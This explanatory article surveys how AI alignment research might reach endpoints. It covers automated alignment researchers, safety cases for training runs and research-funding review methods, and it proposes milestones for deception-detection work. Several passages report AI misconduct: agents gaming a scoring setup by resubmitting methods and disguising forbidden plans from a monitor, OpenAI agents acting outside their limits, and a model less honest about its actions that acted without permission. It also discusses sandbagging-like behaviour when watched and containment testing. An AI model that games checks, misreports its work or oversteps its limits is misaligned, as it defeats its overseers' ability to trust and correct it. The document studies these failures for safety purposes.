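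Under its May 2026 plan, ARIA wants to demonstrate its tools in fields such as secure software, energy grids and clinical trials. It will have succeeded if people can safely use AI where a human now has to supervise it, with "stronger guarantees than human teams alone can provide". Outsiders could check this in a given field, for example by counting the security flaws that AI and human teams each leave in the same software. But a safe way to balance an electricity grid would be little evidence that a general-purpose assistant is safe. ARIA narrowed its goal considerably, but it published the change and the reasons for it.

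### Two company programmes

In autumn 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company expected its AI systems to work at the level of a research intern by September 2026. More advanced AI researchers would follow by March 2028, according to The Information. OpenAI says it has reached the first target, "according to our measurements". It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system planned for 2028 would also set its own research questions, Fortune (2026) reports.

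By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures effort rather than results, so three days of agent work on an experiment that nobody can use raise it as much as three days that lead to a discovery.

The aim is also broader than the Superalignment team's, because OpenAI now wants the automated researcher to advance "deep learning and alignment". A system that made the next model far more capable but contributed nothing to its alignment could arguably meet the 2028 target.

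Anthropic's work is closer to the old plan. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduces specified safety failures with little human help. A month later, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Jan Leike) reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers at the Superalignment team's old problem of training a strong model with a weak supervisor.

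| Programme | Goal | Money | Deadline | Measure of success | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions, or from attempting them | Over £15 million | None stated | Substantial breakthroughs on either question | AI Security Institute, with expert advisers |
| Safeguarded AI | Use AI safely where people must now supervise it | Includes £18 million moved to tools | End of 2027, in the 2025 plan | Demonstrations in critical fields | ARIA |
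| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | A system that does AI research under human supervision | Not public | March 2028 | OpenAI's own measurements | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's automated alignment researchers | AI systems that find ways to reduce alignment failures | About $4 per agent-hour, without training hardware | None stated | Share of the gap to a perfect test score | Automated tests chosen by Anthropic's researchers |

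### Ten failures and how Anthropic scored them

Anthropic's measure is the most exact of the four. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to repair ten failures in much smaller models. They chose failures that already had public benchmarks (standard scored tests).

| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed by the best method |
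|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
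| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | 26% |

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote a short paper proposing a method. A second Claude model read the code and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark's own data. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents repeated this until the scores stopped improving, for up to 48 hours.

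The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result:

gap closed = (new score − starting score) ÷ (1 − starting score)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 closes 0.3 of a 0.6 gap, or 50%. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* results and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. If it achieves nothing on one benchmark, the whole score is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only on the easiest test.

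Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They kept one further benchmark hidden from the agents, and the leading method scored better on it than the untrained model for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In Petri, an auditing tool that tries to provoke bad behaviour in simulated conversations, the repaired models did better in almost every comparison. When agents trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

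### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues asked 28 people for ideas, all of whom had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored the same way. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

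The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and got a result after each one, while the researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not improve them. Anthropic therefore does not treat the experiment as a direct comparison between the two, but mainly as evidence for dividing the work, with agents finding promising methods and people refining them.

Chen and colleagues add that the best of 150 noisy scores will overstate how good the method is. If all 150 methods truly closed 50% of the gap and random error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would typically be about 63%. The hidden benchmark and the Petri audits show that the improvements were real, but they do not remove this advantage from the comparison with people.

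On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities, so the agents needed only a small gain to win. Anthropic's summary also makes the difference look larger than it was. On deception, it compares 85% for Claude with 20% for six human ideas, but the 85% is the average of Claude's best results over several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. Anthropic says in the same summary that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

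The researchers then started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents read the same literature in both cases, so this doesn't show that they could manage without human research. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used a single published technique.

The cost may matter more than who won. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960 in computing for the agents themselves. Eight hours of human work cost $1,200 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid its researchers.

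### What ten repairs show about alignment

Doctors can add up deaths from each type of cancer, so progress against lung cancer shows up in the overall cancer death rate. Alignment has no such total, because nobody has a complete list of failures or an agreed weight for each. A model with ten repaired failures may still have an eleventh that is more dangerous. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, which leaves the agents without a target.

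Repairing one failure can also make another worse. The main experiments treated each failure separately, but a further experiment addressed all ten together. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Anthropic calls the winning method about 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure, but that procedure presumably addresses more than these ten failures. The same kind of audit both guided Sonnet's search and measured the result, so the 65% is weaker evidence than success on a hidden test would be.

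None of this shows how the repaired models would behave in ordinary use. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last after further reinforcement learning on other tasks, a kind of training that companies use heavily.

Cheating by the agents is another source of doubt. A monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and in some it disguised a forbidden plan. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such intentions in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

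The results are good evidence that AI systems can reduce failures that people have already defined and measured. They are much weaker evidence about research whose results people struggle to judge, such as finding information that a model has learned but that does not appear in its output. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated research is dangerous on those tasks because people's judgement is flawed and they miss its errors.

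### A safety case for each training run

Some researchers and companies now want to ask a smaller question more often, which is whether a particular system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers already use them in other safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

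On 28 September 2026, after several incidents in which its agents had acted outside their limits, OpenAI applied the idea to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case. Its main claim might be that a model will do no serious harm during the next stage of training, with three kinds of evidence:

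- **Training:** People and AI agents have checked that the tasks do not reward cheating. Researchers also track how often the model recognises a test, and a high enough rate blocks the run.
- **Containment:** Testers have repeatedly tried to break out of the isolated computers on which the model runs, and engineers have closed the gaps they found.
- **Monitoring:** A live system watches for misbehaviour and pauses the run automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time.

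A colleague outside the training team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a "dissent report", to which the team must reply. The case goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later discovers a weakness that may invalidate the case, the company activates its plan for pausing all affected runs. These details come from 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

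Safety cases could replace one distant goal, like that of 2023, with many local endpoints. A safety case is used to decide whether a particular model, with its safeguards, can go on to the next stage. The evidence concerns a system that already exists, the decision has to come before the run continues, and the answer can be no. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

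OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without asking permission. The tests produced a usable result even though nobody had defined alignment in general. But if a new model only has to match its predecessor, a series of equally flawed models could pass.

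Someone still has to decide what "acceptably safe" means. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because AI systems grow more complex in unexpected ways with each new level of capability.

Small risks also accumulate. If a company has an independent 1% chance of missing a disaster at each approval, its chance of missing at least one over 50 approvals is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. It could meet every local endpoint by its own standard and still run a large total risk.

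A safety case can also succeed without much progress on alignment. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on isolating its models during training. This is prudent, but it means that 20 approved training runs might be evidence of secure computers rather than aligned models.

### Outside judges and common standards

OpenAI's own executives hold the veto over its training runs. The company wants auditors to have enough access to check its safety cases, but such access has been limited so far, according to the Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic offered "employee-like access" to staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, but told its own employees not to share the designs of its models. OpenAI invited METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, to assess its safety systems. METR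 said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

The largest coordinated proposals of 2026 concern shared rules more than a shared research project. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's argument that international standards could provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Such definitions would help outsiders compare safety cases but would not set an endpoint for alignment research.

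OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have also proposed that companies show their safeguards are adequate before a model crosses each set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that at the first level they would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. They would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives the next three words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4.

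Perplexity is precise but currently a poor basis for a common rule. Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and do not reflect improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published figures with internal code, so nobody outside the company can verify them.

### Whether alignment can be finished

There is a serious argument that alignment never ends, in which case reaching local endpoints would be enough to count as success. Each generation of models can do things that the previous one couldn't, so it may fail in ways that nobody has seen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that any list of worrying scenarios will be incomplete, because people should expect some outcomes from frontier AI that they could not have anticipated. If so, a method that worked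 on every past model may still fail on the next.

MIRI thinks developers should estimate the total risk of an approach and halt it if the risk exceeds the expected benefits, rather than simply keep extending the list. Safety cases for single runs could support such a decision only if someone also added up the risks across runs.

One reply is that the human programme could end if people showed that an AI system does alignment research at least as well as the best human researchers, without deceiving them or sabotaging the results. AI systems would then align each new generation, though new problems would keep appearing. Anthropic describes a cautious version of this, saying it might one day want Claude to align its stronger successors directly.

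The first half of that condition seems testable. People could give the system research problems with known answers, or ask it to find faults planted in other models. The second half, whether the system is trustworthy, is the alignment problem again, though for a single system whose work people can still partly follow. That is easier than aligning every future system, but testers would still have to rule out that the system behaves well only while they are checking it.

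The experiment with Sonnet 5 offers modest support. A weaker model improved a slightly stronger one, but people chose the ten failures and ran the audit. In a real handover, the AI systems would also have to decide what to test. Small errors could accumulate from one generation to the next unless the systems became better at detecting them. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment will fall behind capability, because some failures appear only after days of work, so each experiment on them would take much longer than 30 minutes.

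OpenAI wants its automated researcher to work under human supervision, so reaching its 2028 target would not amount to a handover. The company has also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can be done safely.

Altman and Brockman think humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They want society to decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. A permanent limit would give alignment researchers a final generation of systems to work on, and so perhaps an endpoint. But they want the limits to rise as confidence in safety methods grows, and each increase would bring another generation of systems to align.

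## Reviews, milestones and stopping rules for open-ended research

Funders of research on cancer, the brain or AI alignment have to decide which projects to continue, even if the research never ends. They have four main ways of deciding.

| Method | Who decides | How often | On what evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical milestones with the power to cancel | A manager at the funding agency | As often as every three months | Whether the team has met agreed targets | The manager loosens the targets, or cancels for other reasons |
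| Long grants that tolerate early failure | The funder, with advice from leading scientists | About every five years | A scientist's best work and future plans | Money goes to unproductive work for years |
| Periodic re-competition | Expert reviewers and the funder | Every two to five years | A new proposal and recent results | Scientists choose safe projects |
| Standing outside panels | Usually the funder, after the panel's advice | From monthly to yearly | Reports, data and interviews, mostly from the programme | The panel has no power or too little information |

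### How ARPA-E changes and ends projects

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) has funded risky energy technology for the US government since 2009. Most public funders leave researchers largely alone once they have awarded a grant. At ARPA-E, a programme director agrees on technical milestones with each team, reviews its progress every quarter, and can change the budget, schedule or milestones. The director can also recommend ending the project.

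The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, examined this system at the request of Congress in *ARPA-E’s Internal Operations* (2017). They found that the average award was $2.3 million. Directors rated a project green if it was on track, yellow if it had missed milestones but could recover, and red if it had missed crucial ones and might not recover.

ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 projects early, or 6%, though the chapter that gives these figures elsewhere lists only 234 completed projects, which would make the share 11%. Either way, directors changed projects far more often than they ended them. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the share with any milestone change is probably higher because the agency's database did not separately record changes to a milestone's target or date. On average, directors added $200,000 and half a year to a project.

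These changes can be sensible, since researchers learn new things after the milestones are set. Directors sometimes made later milestones harder when a team met the early ones easily. But directors can also use this power to replace a goal with an easier one, which is called goal substitution. If a team misses its target of a battery costing $100 per kilowatt-hour and the director changes the target to $150, the project's rating can go from red to green without the battery getting any better. As the National Academies pointed out, the agency would have to record why it changed each milestone to show whether the change came from learning or leniency.

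A rigid cancellation rule would cause different mistakes. Of the projects rated red in one quarter, 66% were red again in the next, 29% were yellow and 5% were green. If the same odds apply after a second red rating, cancelling projects after two red quarters in a row would end about a third of them just before their ratings improved. Some projects did recover from consecutive red quarters and ran to the end.

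Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ’em*, used ARPA-E's internal data to study how its staff abandoned, cut back or expanded projects. Staff often changed projects, especially their schedules, and reacted more strongly to poor performance than to good. Projects whose schedules or budgets had been cut were less likely to produce short-term results than other projects that ended up a similar size.

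Goldstein and Kearney conclude that this kind of management reduces the risk across a set of projects. Their result is consistent with staff having correctly identified the weaker projects. But a budget cut can also damage a good project, for example if the team has to dismiss its only specialist halfway through. The people who rated the projects also helped decide their budgets, so the ratings are not an independent check on the budget decisions.

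The power to stop a project later may make it easier to take risks at the start. About half of ARPA-E's projects would not have received money if the agency had chosen proposals by review score alone. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, found that directors favoured proposals on which reviewers disagreed, with no significant loss in short-term performance.

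A new National Academies committee reported in August 2026. According to the news site Grist, the committee found that ARPA-E's $4 billion had led to more than $20 billion in additional funding and over 1,400 patents, and that funded projects were much more likely than rejected ones to obtain patents and investment. The comparison with rejected projects is more informative than the totals, but the funded projects may have done better anyway, because directors chose them as more promising. The comparison also tests ARPA-E's money, advice and reviews together, so it can't show how much the quarterly reviews contributed. The committee asked for performance measures that reward risk taking, and for better reporting of what the agency learns from projects that miss their milestones, according to the National Academies' *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*.

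Officials can also cancel a project for reasons unrelated to its results. Clean Air Task Force's *Continued uncertainty* (2026) counts nearly 650 awards, worth about $23 billion, that were at risk in a recent review across the US Department of Energy. Some recipients sued, alleging that the department had singled out states that vote Democratic. A stopping rule can't prevent this, but if the funder publishes the rule in advance, outsiders can at least see whether a cancellation followed it.

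### The questions DARPA asks

ARPA-E's founders modelled it on the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military. George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions that the agency still uses to assess every proposed programme. In slightly different words, DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* asks:

1. What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
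2. How do people do it today, and what are the limits?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
4. Who cares, and what difference would success make?
5. What are the risks?
6. How much money does it need?
7. When will it be finished?
8. Which mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it has worked?

In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team had at least partial answers to most of these questions, but it had no mid-term exam. Its final exam was to convince a community of researchers that it had succeeded, and OpenAI never defined who belonged to that community.

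In the 1960s and 1990s, DARPA's managers mostly relied on choosing the right people. Tony Tether, its director from 2001, made more use of "go/no-go" milestones, which end a project if the team misses them. During this period the share of DARPA's money going to academic researchers fell by half. This may be because strict milestones suit university research badly, but Tether also wanted to move the agency closer to military use, which would also have reduced the academic share.

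Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2018), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, argue that this style of management needs a mission with quantifiable goals and intermediate goals. They suggest that the US BRAIN Initiative may be a poor fit, because there is no practical way to measure how well scientists understand the brain. That is true of the initiative's ultimate aim, but less true of its tools, because managers can set tests for them.

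### What an early review is worth

An example shows why funders like to pay in stages. Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 10% chance of a result worth 600. Its expected value is 0.1 × 600 − 100, or −40, so the funder would do better to keep the money.

Now suppose the funder spends 20 first, holds a review, and spends the other 80 only if the project passes. The review passes every project that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail. The chance of passing is 10% + 0.2 × 90%, or 28%, and the expected cost is 20 + 0.28 × 80, or 42.4. The expected benefit is still 60, so the project is now worth 17.6.

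If the review also rejects half of the projects that would have succeeded, the expected benefit drops to 30. The chance of passing falls to 23% and the expected cost to 38.4. The expected value is then −8.4, so the funder still expects to lose money after paying for the review.

The general formula for this example is

value = 0.1 × *s* × 600 − 20 − 80 × (0.1*s* + 0.9*f*) = 52*s* − 72*f* − 20,

where *s* is the share of future successes that pass and *f* is the share of future failures that pass.

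| Future successes that pass | Future failures that pass | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% (the same as no review) | −40 |
| 100% | 0% | 32 |
| 100% | 20% | 17.6 |
| 66% | 20% | about 0 |
| 50% | 20% | −8.4 |
| 50% | 50% | −30 |

A review is therefore useful only to the extent that reviewers can tell good work from bad. A vague goal makes this harder. If neuroscientists can't agree on what early progress towards "understanding the brain" would look like, reviewers may pass good and bad projects at about the same rate, as in the last row. More frequent reviews would not help, because reviewers would still have no reliable sign of progress to look for.

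The example also suggests that reviewers should be fairly lenient. Stopping a project that would have succeeded loses 520 (600 minus the 80 saved), whereas continuing one that will fail wastes only 80. At the time of the review, a project is worth continuing if its chance of success is more than 80 in 600, or about 13%. Good reviewers would therefore knowingly continue many projects that will probably fail, so ARPA-E's low cancellation rate does not in itself show that its directors were too lenient.

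Real funders don't know these probabilities and usually have to guess the value of a breakthrough. The example also assumes that scientists would attempt the same project whether or not they expected a review.

### Long grants and the Howard Hughes investigators

Scientists who will lose their funding after one bad result have a good reason to repeat what has already worked. In the economist Gustavo Manso's mathematical model of this problem, a funder who wants people to explore new approaches should tolerate early failure, reward long-term success and give useful feedback along the way. The funder should also promise not to dismiss someone for poor early results, even when dismissal would by then be the efficient choice. Paying in stages does the opposite, because it saves money by stopping early.

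In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tested this idea by comparing American biologists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, with similar scientists who depended mainly on NIH grants.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds people rather than projects. It usually appointed scientists for five years and renewed most of them at least once. For each renewal review, they submitted their five most notable papers and a short plan, then defended their work before a panel of leading researchers from outside HHMI. The first review was fairly lenient and the second much stricter. Scientists who lost their appointment still received money for two years while they looked for other support. By contrast, a typical NIH grant paid for a specified project for three to five years, and a scientist whose project failed had a poor chance of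 renewal.

Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. They had no list of the scientists HHMI narrowly rejected, so they compared the investigators with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. To make the groups more alike, they used characteristics such as earlier papers, NIH funding and career stage to estimate each scientist's probability of getting an HHMI appointment, then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI investigators. In one version, a prize winner with probability *p* has a weight of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), so someone with a 50% chance counts as one person and someone with a 10% chance as a ninth.

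The HHMI investigators published 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers that were among the most cited 1% of their year. They also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that ranked lower by citations than their own lowest-ranked paper from before the appointment. Their work used newer scientific keywords and appeared in a wider range of journals. These results are what one would expect if the scientists were taking more risks.

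The size of the effect is less certain, because HHMI did not choose its investigators at random and may have noticed promise that doesn't show up in publication records. It also gave them generous budgets and prestige, and prestige alone can attract citations. Azoulay and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations as far as their data allowed, but they could not separate the effect of tolerating early failure from the effects of HHMI's longer grants, better feedback and greater freedom.

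When HHMI investigators applied for NIH grants between 2003 and 2008, NIH's reviewers gave their proposals worse scores than the prize winners' proposals. The reviewers may have disliked the investigators' riskier ideas, but the investigators may also have put less work into applications they didn't depend on.

None of these studies directly compared HHMI's method with ARPA-E's. ARPA-E leaves much of the exploring to programme directors, who pick risky ideas and then hold researchers to targets, while HHMI leaves it to the scientists. This makes HHMI's approach more attractive when nobody can write a good milestone, but it depends on finding people who will use the freedom well. HHMI picked from scientists who had already succeeded, so extending the same terms to a whole new field would be risky. In alignment, a highly cited paper may also do little to make AI systems safer.

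### Re-competition and outside panels

Milestones measure a project against what its team promised. A team can meet every milestone while another group develops a much better idea. Re-competition corrects this by making the team compete again with other applicants, as the Human Brain Project's groups had to do every two years after 2015.

The drawback is that competing for grants takes time and rewards quick results. A team that has to reapply six months before a two-year grant runs out can show only 18 months of work. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, and by 1984 he had strong evidence that it worked. When he applied for renewal that year, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow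 our advice." He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

The story supports both sides. Reviewers misjudged the most important idea, but NIH still paid for it, allowed him to change his plans and recognised the result at the next grant competition. He thought NIH would have ended his funding if he had not had strong data by then. We rarely hear about scientists who took the same risk and failed.

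Outside panels can question a programme's whole aim, which the manager of a single project usually can't, but they rarely control the money. The President's Cancer Panel could report delays directly to the President but could not cancel anything. In the Human Brain Project, mediators led to real changes in 2015, but the board of directors brought them in only after the project was in crisis. A standing panel could have raised the same conflicts of interest earlier if the leaders had been required to show it how they divided the money.

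What a review panel can judge also depends on its timing and the information it has. Congress ordered the National Academies' first review of ARPA-E after six years of operation. According to Physics Today, the committee was frustrated at having to judge the agency before its projects' results were evident. It concluded that ARPA-E was "not failing" and warned that pressure for short-term successes could harm it. The committee could mainly assess how the agency worked, using data that ARPA-E supplied. The experts who assessed the Human Brain Project similarly relied on 15 indicators that the project had set for itself.

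A programme can lose its own independent assessors even more easily. The US Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations divided its projects into phases and planned independent assessments at the main decision points. GAO, the government's audit office, reports that the office shrank from 285 staff to about 40 between January and June 2025 and lost all its independent assessment staff. By November, 35 of its roughly 100 projects were due for termination. A funder that wants lasting outside review would have to give the review panel its own budget, fixed terms and a right to see the programme's data.

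### Three tests for research on detecting deception

"Detecting deception in AI models" is a typical vague aim. It doesn't specify which models, what counts as deception or how many cases a method may miss. A funder could replace it with two milestones and a stopping rule. The numbers below are invented, and a real funder would have to debate them.

The tool milestone might be a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity while the model answers questions. Other researchers would train several models to lie about certain subjects, so they would know which answers were lies. Within two years, the detector would have to flag at least 90% of the lies and no more than 1% of the honest answers, on models its developers had never seen.

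This milestone leaves out deception that a model learns without anyone intending it, which may look different inside the model. It also leaves out how rare deception is in ordinary use. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then 100,000 answers contain 100 lies, of which the detector catches 90. It also flags 999 honest answers, so people would have to check about 12 alarms for each lie they find.

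The prediction milestone would test whether the team understands when a model deceives. Outsiders would write 200 new situations, such as one where a model has failed at a task and must report on it. The team could study the model but not run it in these situations. For each situation, the team would submit a probability that the model will deceive the user. The outsiders would then run the model and score the predictions.

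A common scoring method averages the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes, counting deception as 1 and honesty as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of an 80% chance of deception scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the model does deceive, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. To pass, the team might need a score no more than half that of people who have only read the model's earlier answers. Without this comparison, the team could pass just by knowing, for example, that the model nearly always lies about unfinished work.

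The outsiders can score only situations where they can establish the truth, so a model that deceives people only when they can't check would look honest in all 200. Predicting deception accurately is also not enough to prevent it.

A stopping rule could compare the detector with a cheaper method, in which a second AI model reads the conversation and guesses whether an answer is a lie. If the detector were not at least 10 percentage points more accurate after 18 months, the funder would stop paying for this approach. An outside panel that received no money from the project would run the test. The funder would have to publish its reasons if it overruled the panel, and researchers would get six months' pay to wind down their work.

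This test would need many cases to be reliable. Suppose the cheap method is truly right 70% of the time and the detector 85%, so the project should continue. If the panel tries each method on a separate set of 100 answers, the measured difference will fall below 10 points by chance about 19% of the time. With 1,000 answers each, this happens only about once in 300 tests. In the earlier funding example, wrongly stopping a success cost much more than continuing a failure, so the larger test would be worth paying for.

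The stopping rule ends one line of work without establishing why the approach failed or whether it would work on later models or with better training data. It doesn't show that deception is undetectable. Companies also can't use the rule to decide whether to release a particular model, which is the purpose of a safety case. A detector could pass all three tests and still fail on more capable models, so outsiders would have to repeat the tests with new situations for each new generation of models.
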